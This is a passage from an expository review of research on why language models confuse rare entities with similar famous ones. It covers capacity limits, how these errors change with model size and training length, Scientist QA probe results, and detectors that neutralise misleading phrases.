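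One might expect the best small memory to forget some facts, or to be unsure about many statements. Guo and Li prove that it instead gives every fact the same high confidence, gives that same confidence to a fraction *q* of the false statements, and gives all other false statements zero. The space it needs, in bits per fact, is

log₂(1/q).

With ten bits per fact, the memory accepts one false statement in 1,024, but with three bits it accepts one in eight. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also removing facts, because the errors and the facts have identical scores.

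If the memory keeps a ten-bit code for each fact, for example, it will also accept any other statement whose code matches a stored one. Bloom filters, which programmers use to check whether an item belongs to a set, save space in a similar way. Longer codes would prevent more of these accidental matches but would take more space.

Suppose there are a thousand possible birthplaces, so 999 statements about where Marovec was born are false. At ten bits per fact, the memory will on average accept about one of them as confidently as the truth. At five bits, it will accept about 31. However, the theorem treats each statement separately, although only one birthplace per person can be true. If every question were about a known person, a memory could avoid errors by using about ten bits per person to record the right city, but it would then give arbitrary cities for unknown people.

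Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers, which they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The transformers gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and they accepted more false strings when the penalty for missing a true one was increased. In a model with one parameter per fact, the scores used about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random numbers or real book numbers. Those runs used 14 to 22 percent more than the minimum.

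Guo and Li argue that limited capacity could matter even in a large model, because only a small part of that capacity may be used for arbitrary facts. Learning grammar and reasoning reduces training error more, and standard methods discourage memorising. In the fine-tuning runs, the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 in the small networks.

When two statements share a code, the memory confuses them because of how it stores them, which is a kind of interference. No memory of the same size could do better on average, so an error can be optimal and still come from interference. The theorem also doesn't explain amalgamated answers, because it assumes random facts and ignores fame and similarity. In its setting, a false statement about Marovec is no more likely to contain Marovic's birthplace than anyone else's. To predict borrowed attributes, the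 theory would have to give similar entities similar codes, as overlapping keys do.

### What each account predicts

The table assumes that Marovec is rare, that Marovic is her famous near-namesake, and that the model gives Marovec the wrong birthplace.

| Observation | Crosstalk | Guessing | Over-generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entity supplies the wrong attribute | Marovic, or many people through small overlaps | No particular person; the city is a common birthplace | The group of people who fit the rule |
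| Effect of name similarity | More similar names cause more errors, and a different neighbour brings a different answer | Little, unless similar names really do indicate a birthplace | Strong only if the rule is about names |
| Consistency over repeated samples | High if the leak is strong | High if one city dominates, low if many are about equally common | High, with the same answer for other exceptions |
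| Effect of weakening Marovic's birthplace | Oslo can win if the model stored it | Little change | Little change, unless the rule weakens too |
| Effect of more capacity | Fewer errors if crowding causes the overlap, but less benefit if similar names cause it | Fewer errors if the model uses the room to learn rare facts | Fewer errors if the model stores exceptions, but it may keep applying the rule |

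Repeated sampling is the least useful test for telling these explanations apart. When Kalai and colleagues let four models answer only if two attempts agreed, all four made fewer errors, so some wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. But a wrong answer that stays the same could come from strong overshadowing, a guess that favours one common city, or an over-generalised rule.

The explanations are also not always distinct. Many small overlaps in a linear memory can produce the same common answer as a guess. If a hundred people born in Lisbon share a name, the shared name makes their keys overlap and also gives the model a basis for learning a rule that links the name to Lisbon.

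Weakening one popular fact, here Marovic's birthplace, gives a clearer test, provided that the change leaves the rest of the model alone. If the model then answers Oslo, it had stored something about Marovec, and Marovic's birthplace was interfering. If it still doesn't answer Oslo, the result is harder to interpret. A model that never stored Marovec's birthplace would, without Marovic's influence, give the birthplace of the next most similar person.

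## Do larger models and longer training make the error better or worse?

A larger model can store more rare facts, so it could make fewer amalgamated errors whether the cause is crosstalk, guessing or over-generalisation. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the relative hallucination rate R instead rises with the logarithm of model size. *Predictable Confabulations*, which tested models on scholarly references, found that larger models recall more references correctly, including references to less famous papers. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different quantities and the evidence that R rises with size is weak.

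### Does R really rise with size?

Zhang and colleagues give the effect of size the same form as the effects of imbalance and length:

R(N) = γ log(N/N_c)

Here N is the number of parameters, and γ and N_c are fitted constants. Larger models may compress their training data more efficiently, and this may merge rare facts into popular patterns.

The fairest comparison is within one family of models, whose members have a similar design and differ mainly in size. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five Pythia models on random tokens, with these results for R:

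| Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The average rises by about five percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. Most of that rise occurs between the two largest models. At 50:1 and 100:1, the smallest model has a higher rate than the largest. At 10:1, R drops from 57.4 to 38.9 percent between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then jumps to 66.3 percent at 1.4 billion. These swings make the table weak evidence for any steady effect of size.

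The gaps between model families are much larger. On event dates at 10:1, R was 16.5 percent for Pythia-410M and 45.7 percent for Llama-2-7B, but these models differ in their earlier training and design as well as their size. Microsoft's Phi-2 has about as many parameters as the largest Pythia model, but its average R on random tokens was 88.7 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for the Pythia model, a gap wider than the whole range within the Pythia family. Phi-2 also had a higher R than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, at three of the four ratios on both event dates and locations.

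The training settings also differed. According to the 2025 paper, the Pythia and Phi models updated their weights after every 16 examples, while the models with 6 or 7 billion parameters updated theirs after every example. The larger models therefore made 16 times as many updates over the same 40 passes through the data, at the same learning rate.

The 2025 experiments are better evidence because the researchers trained the models from scratch on random tokens, which removed any differences in earlier training. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, though they again came from several families.

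Zhang and colleagues also note that their law resembles an earlier finding about memorisation, in which the amount of training text a model can reproduce also rises with the logarithm of its size. They take this as a sign that hallucination is a by-product of the generalisation that follows memorisation. However, their test questions came from the training data, so a model that memorises more should also get more of the rare questions right.

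### The error rises and then falls

Measuring R only at the end of training can miss how it changed along the way. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, measured it after every pass through the data. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, on random-token statements like those of Zhang and colleagues. The imbalance ratio was 5:1, 25:1 or 100:1, and the datasets contained 0.26, 2.6 or 26 million tokens.

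In many of these runs, R climbed to nearly 100 percent early in training and eventually fell to zero. The same model trained on the same data could therefore show almost complete overshadowing or none, depending on when the researchers tested it.

Larger models reached the peak sooner, spent less time above 90 percent and recovered faster, so the curves for a small and a large model can cross. The larger model may have the higher R early in training because it learns the frequent answer sooner, and the smaller model may have the higher R later because it is still learning the exceptions. If Zhang and colleagues tested their models before the recovery was complete, R could rise with size in their results even though larger models eventually do better. This is a guess, because they trained the models from scratch until convergence but don't report how R changed during training.

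A higher imbalance ratio also shortened the period of overshadowing, which seems to contradict the finding that imbalance makes the error worse. The reason is probably that Huang, Yan and colleagues kept the total size of the dataset fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to learn. One statement in six is rare at 5:1, but only one in 101 is rare at 100:1, which is about a seventeenth as many. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the number of rare statements constant as they raised the ratio. The number of rare statements evidently matters as well as the ratio.

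With more data, overshadowing began after fewer passes but took more passes to disappear. It started sooner because one pass through the largest dataset involves a hundred times as many updates as one through the smallest. If each rare statement occurs once per pass, the slower recovery means that the models had to see each one more often when there were more of them to learn.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment by fine-tuning the 70-million-parameter model on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, the answer is "Pure Nova" for five conditions of a "Starfire Crystal Engine" and "Quantum Flux" for a sixth, "cold ignition". Recovery was generally slower than on the same amount of random tokens. The initial rise was short or absent, probably because a model already trained on English learns the frequent pattern almost at once.

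### Why the rare answer comes last

Huang, Yan and colleagues explain the curve by the share of the training error, or loss, that comes from rare statements. For example, if a group has five frequent statements and one rare one, each with a starting loss of 10, the rare statement accounts for 17 percent of the total, so most of each update pushes the model toward the frequent answer. If the loss on each frequent statement falls to 0.2 while the loss on the rare one is still 10, the rare statement accounts for 91 percent, and training mostly corrects the rare answer. In their runs, R began to fall as this share approached its peak, whatever the size of the model.

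The two-fact linear memory also makes the mistake first and corrects it later. But a model that learned the rule "events happen in Dubai" first and its exceptions later would produce a similar curve. These datasets again pair many different details with the same answer, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether the error comes from crosstalk or over-generalisation.

The loss share also partly restates the result, because if a model learns the frequent statements first, the rare ones must account for a growing share of the remaining loss. A stronger test would give more weight to the loss on the rare statements from the start of training. If the explanation is right, the peak should shrink or disappear.

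Zucchet and colleagues saw a comparable delay. For a period during training, their small networks gave only common attribute values. The length of this period grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and it depended more on the distribution of the data than on the size of the network. They suggest that some abilities that seem to need a large model may instead need longer training. Developers often train larger models for longer, so people comparing released models can confuse the effects of size and training length.

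More training can also destroy knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a network on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. They reproduced the collapse in a simple network with no attention layers and conclude that new facts corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of old knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on some of the original people didn't cause this damage, so the harm came from the new facts rather than from further training itself.

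Learning is also unsteady on more natural text. *LMEnt* (2025) compared versions of a model saved 20,000 training steps apart. The model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in the interval and learned 8 percent of those that had appeared only one to ten times. It learned the largest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 steps, so it was probably still improving when training ended.

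A large model is trained on much of its text only once, so the number of times a fact is mentioned takes the place of the number of passes. A finished model may therefore have facts at every point on the curve, with the error already reduced for famous ones and still near its peak for obscure ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues make a related argument about Llama-2-7B, which was trained on trillions of tokens. They believe that the amount and variety of its data prolong overshadowing more than its size shortens it. Their own experiments stop at 26 million tokens, so they are extrapolating very far beyond their results.

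### Larger models recall rarer papers

*Predictable Confabulations* measured correct recall in fully trained models. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Energy", with 8.6 million published works, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier, raising its score for details that matched and lowering it for details that were contradicted. The researchers then multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic.

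To the results of 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

S is the number of published works on the topic, and N is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the coefficients to make sense. (The paper uses P for parameters, but here P already stands for the imbalance ratio.) The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

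Take microfinance loan repayment, a topic with 1,341 works. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the three terms are 1.34, 1.44 and −5.19. They add up to −2.41, and σ(−2.41) is 0.08. With 405 billion parameters the first term becomes 3.86, the sum is 0.11 and the predicted quality is 0.53. The same calculation for the broadest and narrowest topics gives:

| Topic | Published works | Quality at 8 billion | Quality at 405 billion |
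|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8,631,334 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Microfinance loan repayment | 1,341 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Larger models do better on all three topics, but the narrowest one remains difficult. On the fitted curve, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many publications on the topic. This ratio doesn't measure the value of training data, because a count of published works is only a rough proxy for what a model was trained on, and extra publications add new papers to recall as well as further mentions of old ones.

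The citation counts are more direct evidence about rare items. Among references that were essentially correct, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across the ten models with enough correct references to compare, the median tended to fall as model size increased, with a rank correlation of −0.79. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also relies on larger models knowing more obscure facts, and uses tests of such facts to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. It cites Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy on rare facts rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within the BLOOM family.

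The fitted curve is looser. It accounts for 60 percent of the variation in quality (an R² of 0.60, unrelated to the hallucination rate R). Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and the number of publications adds 18 percentage points. Other differences between models matter a good deal, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, without extended reasoning, averaged 0.05. The study is also correlational, and the models differ in size and in training data, which the researchers could not access. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the others ran the check against human reviewers. In that check, the service never certified a fabricated reference as real, though it failed to confirm some real papers.

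The curve is based on the idea that a larger network has a lower noise floor. But the researchers chose the S-shaped function because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that the data are also consistent with other explanations. Any theory in which larger models learn more rare facts predicts a similar rise. The curve also can't be extrapolated far. The researchers estimate that a score of 0.90 on the school-dropout topic would take a model with about 50 trillion parameters, while their published, rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the 405 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit.

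### Room for facts, and how a model learns them

Extra parameters could help by giving the model more room or by making rare facts easier to learn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that these benefits are linked. They start with a simple network that has to learn several tasks with a limited number of features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. They prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

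Suppose that a common task makes up half of the data and a rare one makes up 5 percent. In both tasks, the first feature is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. Multiplying these values by each task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.5, 0.125, 0.056 and 0.031 for the common task's first four features, and 0.05 for the rare task's best feature. A network with room for three features learns only the common task's, while a network with room for four also learns the rare task's best feature. More training doesn't help the smaller network, because it already has the three most useful features. In the researchers' runs, training for up to ten times longer brought no improvement.

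A larger network also retains what it learns for longer. Once it has mastered the common tasks, they produce only weak updates, which don't disturb the features it has learned for the rare task. In a small network, the common tasks keep producing strong updates that overwrite what the network learned from the last rare example. The researchers showed this by withholding a rare task for a while and then presenting many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while large networks retained it and learned more with each batch.

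They found the same pattern in OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of clock arithmetic. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions of these tasks. The researchers also measured how closely updates from ordinary text matched the direction that would change performance on the comparison task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.10 for a model with 20 million parameters and varied widely from batch to batch. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero and varied much less.

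Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues call this interference. It happens during training and can erase a fact, whereas the crosstalk central to knowledge overshadowing disturbs the recall of a fact that is still in the weights. A larger model might make fewer errors because it has less of either. The researchers' tasks also require a general pattern rather than single facts, and they present their account as one of several that probably apply together.

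Their result implies that longer training should work when the model has room for everything in its data. The 70-million-parameter model in the random-token experiments recovered completely, presumably because its dataset was small enough to fit. A model without enough room may never recover, however long it trains.

How much a model learns about rare entities depends on its optimizer, the method used to update its weights, as well as on its capacity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared two optimizers, Muon and Adam, using the same model and data. In their factual task, a model with 160 million parameters learned about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned more about the rare people with Muon, so it must have had room for more rare facts than it learned with Adam.

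Muon makes each update equally large in every independent direction, so the weights change as fast for a rare fact with its own direction as for a frequent one. The researchers still got strong gains on people who appear rarely in the training data when they used Muon only on the parts of the model that act as associative memories. They saw little improvement when they used it only on the attention weights that determine which tokens the model draws on.

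Their theory shows how large the effect can be in a linear memory that has to learn 10,000 facts, when each frequent fact occurs 16 times as often as each rare one. A single step of plain gradient descent, large enough to give the frequent facts a probability of 90 percent, leaves the rare ones at about 0.02 percent. A single Muon step brings all the facts to nearly 90 percent. Adam falls in between, depending on how the network represents the facts. With further training, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts first widened and then closed under all three methods, much as R rose and then fell.

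The theory assumes that all keys are perpendicular, so facts don't interfere with each other during recall. Imbalance can therefore hold back rare facts even without interference. To support the assumption, the researchers report that the keys of 3,000 facts in Llama-3-8B were close to perpendicular on average. That average is little evidence about the few pairs that matter here, such as two people with nearly the same name. The researchers also didn't record which wrong answers the model gave about rare people, so Muon's advantage is evidence about learning but not yet about borrowed attributes.

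### Fewer errors, but different ones

R and the reference scores can rise together, because R counts one particular wrong answer while the reference scores increase with right ones. The Llama results in *Predictable Confabulations* contain an example. The paper sorts references into those that SourceVerify fully verified, those it couldn't verify at all, and a group in between. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

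| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified | In-between share of references not fully verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

The in-between group consists largely of real papers with some wrong details. It also includes doubtful cases, and when people checked a sample of these, most were not real. The group shrinks by almost half from the smallest model to the largest, but grows from 40 to 54 percent of the flawed references. Larger models mix up real papers less often, although looking only at the errors could give the opposite impression.

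The smallest models made cruder mistakes. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. These are common answers from models that seem to have stored too little about the subject to confuse one paper with another.

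Borrowed attributes may therefore become more frequent as models grow, and then less frequent again. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found a hint of the initial rise within a single model, where errors based on a learned association were more common for popular subjects than for obscure ones. If a larger model knows as much about obscure subjects as a smaller one knows about familiar ones, it could start to make such errors where the smaller model only guessed. Testing this would require several sizes of one model family, saved at several points in training, and questions that pair each rare entity with a known popular neighbour. Borrowed answers would have to be counted separately from right answers and from common ones.

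## Does the error occur when the model knows the facts about both entities?

A model can only guess at a fact it never learned, so an error about something it demonstrably knows would be better evidence of interference. To find such errors, researchers use probe questions to ask for each relevant fact on its own and check whether the model still gets the combined question wrong. Hu and colleagues do this for 2,925 questions in Scientist QA, a test in which a model chooses between two similar scientists.

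### How Scientist QA works

The researchers took 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and listed each one's occupations, fields, awards, education and posts. They removed the names, turned each list into a vector and scored pairs of scientists by how similar their vectors were, lowering the score when the lists were short. They kept the highest-scoring pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists and added one fact that rules out one of them. ChatGPT then filtered out faulty items.

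One item describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also answers two probes about whether Einstein and Witten each received the prize. A model that answers "yes" about Einstein and "no" about Witten has stated the facts it needs to choose Witten. If it still chooses Einstein, it has attributed Witten's description to the more famous physicist.

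Each question has two versions. One gives only the two names, so the model has to recall the facts, and the other also supplies both scientists' profiles.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Questions with both probes right | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.34% | 60.66% |
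| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 86.26% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.52% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 0% | 79.28% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 97.13% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 97.74% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 85.54% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 87.04% | 53.00% |

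Newer versions of all four model families have since appeared, and they may make fewer of these errors.

The models almost never failed when the prompt included the profiles, so they can follow the logic of the question, including the word "never". The errors mostly appear when the models have to recall the facts from their weights. More thinking, meaning text the model writes for itself before answering, removed about three quarters of the errors for Claude and DeepSeek, but few for GPT-5.2 and none for Gemini.

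Gemini's low error rate is hard to interpret because Gemini also wrote the questions. Random guessing would get 50 percent of the questions wrong, so DeepSeek V3.2 Chat was closer to chance than to a perfect score. And since the question names the competitor, a wrong choice doesn't show that a model would have mentioned Einstein unprompted.

The answer key may also be wrong, because a profile that leaves out a prize or a university could make a false "never" look true. Supplying the profiles wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the key comes from the same profiles. The same ten questions were answered wrongly in all eight settings, and a faulty key could explain some of these errors. But it can't explain the errors in the last column, because a model that knew a fact missing from the key would have given a probe answer that the key marks as wrong.

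### Does a correct probe answer prove knowledge?

Claude at low thinking had answered both probes correctly in 424 of its 699 errors. Some of those probe answers could have been lucky guesses, and the counts that Hu and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate of how many.

Lucky guesses on both probes are too rare to matter much. In each pair of probes, the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If a model knows neither fact and says "yes" to each probe independently with probability *p*, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and both wrong with the same probability. The number of questions with two wrong probe answers therefore estimates the number with two correct guesses. Claude at low thinking got both probes wrong on 25 questions and both right on 2,233. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got both wrong on 51 and both right on 1,741.

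A bigger worry is that a model may know one fact and guess the other. If half its guesses are right, it gets both probes right as often as it gets exactly one right. Claude at low thinking got exactly one right on 667 questions, and it chose the wrong scientist on 40 percent of those. If it got both right by luck on another 667 questions and had the same error rate on them, they would account for about 266 of the 424 errors it made on questions where it got both probes right. That would leave about 158, or 23 percent of all its errors. The same harsh assumption could account for every such error by Claude at high thinking and by DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, but for less than half of Gemini's.

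A correct answer can also be fragile. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on Scientist QA, tested this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They took 453 errors on questions where an earlier check had indicated that the model knew the facts, and applied a stricter probe. The probe compares how strongly the model answers "yes" for each of the two scientists, so a model that answers "yes" to everything gets no credit. They also ran each original question six more times.

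By this standard, the model did not clearly know the facts in 15 percent of the cases. In another 26 percent it knew them but gave the wrong answer in two to four of the six repeats. In 57 percent it knew them and was wrong in at least five of the six. The rest fitted none of these groups. So this model does persist in the error when it knows the facts, but less often than the simpler probe indicated. Nobody has run the stricter check on the commercial models, and their figures could fall too.

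### Fame made the errors less common

If models simply preferred familiar names, they should err more often when the wrong scientist is better known than the right one. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by averaging normalised figures for their Wikipedia page's length, views from 2020 to 2025 and external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61 percent of the questions.

In all eight settings, models made fewer errors on those questions. Claude at low thinking was wrong on 17.4 percent of them, compared with 34.2 percent of the rest. The figures were 8.2 and 13.5 percent for GPT-5.2 at high thinking, and 34.7 and 41.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. Errors were also less common when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1 percent for fame.

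Hu and colleagues think the shortcut comes from associations specific to a relation, such as a strong link between one person and a particular award or institution. They conclude that a general preference for famous names doesn't explain it. This would be consistent with their theorem, which predicts that the model follows the more frequent path, because the relevant frequency would be that of the link and not of the name. But they inferred this explanation by ruling out fame. Nobody has counted the links, because the developers of the tested models keep their training data private.

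Fame might help for a simpler reason. To reject Einstein, a model has to know that he won the Nobel Prize, and facts like that are easier to know about famous people. The probe results also suggest this. When a model got exactly one probe right, its error rate was always higher if it missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than if it missed the fact about the right one. For Gemini at high thinking, the error rates were 40 and 8 percent, respectively, although these come from only 40 and 26 questions.

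This advantage could hide a real preference for famous names. The best check is on questions where the model gave the same answer to both probes, since those answers don't favour either scientist. On these questions, the model chose the more famous scientist between 45 and 50 percent of the time in each of the eight settings.

Claude at low thinking chose the more famous scientist 45 percent of the time, and the small shortfall below half needs no special explanation. It answered 60 percent of these questions correctly. If the wrong scientist was again the more famous one in 61 percent of them, a model with the same accuracy that ignored fame would choose the famous scientist about 48 percent of the time. For every setting, the same estimate is within about five percentage points of the observed rate, above it for some and below it for others. These results show no sign of a general pull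 towards famous names.

An entity's fame may not track how often it appears in training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities occur in Wikidata and in Dolma, and found a correlation of only 0.29. Mozafari and colleagues found that page views, a different proxy, also rank obscure entities poorly. Page views may therefore be unable to reliably rank the two scientists in many Scientist QA pairs.

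Other tests do find that models favour frequent names. Chan and colleagues asked models to compare two entities by size, wealth or age. Frequency was the best predictor of the choices made by an early version of OLMo-2 32B in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong. Partial knowledge therefore can't explain the preference. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* also reports a bias towards popular answers in multiple-choice questions.

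The results are compatible because the questions test different things. Scientist QA often asks which person *lacks* an award or a post, so detailed knowledge of the wrong candidate helps the model answer. The comparison tests ask which entity has more or less of something, and a model that can't tell may choose the name that appeared most often in its training data. A fair test of the frequency account would hold knowledge constant and count the links directly, using a model whose training data is public.

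### What happens when a phrase disappears

Tong and colleagues tried to find which words in a question cause the error. In one of their examples, the model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the musician on the Warner Bros. Records label who was *not* associated with the All-Stars. The model picked Clapton, although the All-Stars detail rules him out. Perhaps it links Warner Bros. more strongly to Clapton, even though the label fits both men.

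To test this idea on Scientist QA, the researchers neutralised one phrase at a time by replacing the vectors that represent its words with the model's average word vector. They measured how much this changed the gap between the two names' scores (the average log-probability per token). Neutralising a phrase about something like an award or a university shifted the gap by 0.45 on average for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Neutralising other words from the same question shifted it by less than 0.04. So a few words account for much of the model's preference between the two names, in both right and wrong answers.

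Tong and colleagues also had the model describe each scientist freely. Where the model had answered wrongly, it mentioned a given phrase in 41 percent of its descriptions of the scientist whose profile contains that phrase, and in 8 percent of its descriptions of the other scientist. They interpret this as evidence that the model binds phrases to particular people. But they chose phrases that distinguish one profile from the other, so any model that knew the two biographies would show such a difference. The difference was also about as large where the model had answered correctly.

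A stronger test used 91 errors in which one phrase favoured the wrong scientist and another favoured the right one. The researchers neutralised one phrase or both, and sampled ten answers each time. As a control, they neutralised random words of the same length.

| What they neutralised | Right answers | Right answers, random words instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | – |
| The phrase favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 38.0% |
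| The phrase favouring the right scientist | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Both phrases | 25.9% | 27.7% |

Removing the misleading phrase helped and removing random words did not, so phrases in the same question can push the model towards different answers. But the model was then right only 52 percent of the time, about what guessing between the two options would give. If it knew the decisive fact well and a single misleading phrase was keeping it from using that fact, removing the phrase should have produced far more right answers. Either other phrases were still misleading the model, or the decisive fact had little influence on its answer even without the misleading phrase. The model also didn't make these errors consistently, since it answered correctly 38 percent of the time with nothing removed.

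The same work includes a controlled test of training frequency. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people, with 40 training sentences for each person. At the greatest imbalance, 28 of one person's sentences linked them to a particular institution, compared with 2 of the other person's. The researchers trained the last four layers of three small models on these sentences, then asked the models to choose between the two people. The prompt included both biographies, and both listed the institution, so it could not help the models choose.

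Mentioning it still moved the scores towards the person the training sentences had linked to it more often. The effect grew from 0.01 at equal exposure to 0.56 at the greatest imbalance for Ministral-3, from 0.03 to 0.23 for Qwen2.5, and from 0.002 to 0.06 for Llama-3.2. It grew in all nine runs.

Both people had the same number of sentences, so neither was more famous. Only the link between person and institution varied, so this is the best support so far for the idea that links matter more than fame. But it does not establish crosstalk. An institution that usually appears with one person is a reasonable clue to that person, so a model that guesses from frequencies would shift in the same direction. The biographies were also in the prompt, so the experiment shows a learned association competing with supplied text rather than with another stored fact. The researchers report the change in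 scores but not how many answers it reversed.

### What a detector can and can't reveal

Tong and colleagues turned the method into a detector of wrong answers. The detector neutralises each two-word stretch of the prompt in turn, deletes the one with the largest effect and repeats the search on what is left. Deleting a misleading phrase should let the model produce the right answer, whereas deleting a useful one should only leave it uncertain. They train a simple classifier on these changes and the model's internal states.

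AUROC measures the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detector scored 0.910 on questions whose facts the model knew and 0.794 on all of Scientist QA. After training on scientists alone, it scored 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It scored 0.747 on grade-school mathematics, perhaps because those errors build up over many steps instead of depending on one phrase.

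Detectors based on disagreement between repeated answers scored at most 0.593 on the known-fact questions. Evidently, many of these errors are consistent, so a user who asked again would often get the same wrong name. The models' own confidence is also an unreliable guide. In the original Scientist QA tests, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat reported the same average confidence, 85 out of 100, for right and wrong answers.

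The detector's accuracy is weaker evidence about what causes the errors. Neutralising random words instead of influential ones lowered Llama's score on the known-fact questions only from 0.908 to 0.889, and using internal states from the unaltered prompt gave 0.894. Neutralising words helped more on new subjects, where it raised Qwen's score from 0.627 to 0.829. This suggests that it captures something that carries over between subjects, but most of the detector's success on questions about scientists doesn't depend on finding a misleading phrase.

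### Why failed access is broader than crosstalk

A model can fail to recall a stored fact even when no other entity competes with it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four ordinary questions about it. Two of those questions were reversed, asking for the subject instead of the object.

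GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In Gemini 3 Pro, popularity had little effect on storage but a larger effect on recall. The model had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth, but it could recall 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. This also fits the fame result, since a model that recalls more about famous scientists can rule them out more easily.

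Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model had to pass only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but all four questions to count as knowing it. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of four independent questions would pass all four only 66 percent of the time. The passage may also have helped the model infer an answer it hadn't stored, though the researchers picked facts that are hard to guess.

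Recall did depend on the direction of the question, however. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts when asked directly and 74.0 percent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, most models did no worse on the reverse questions, so they could pick out answers that they couldn't produce.

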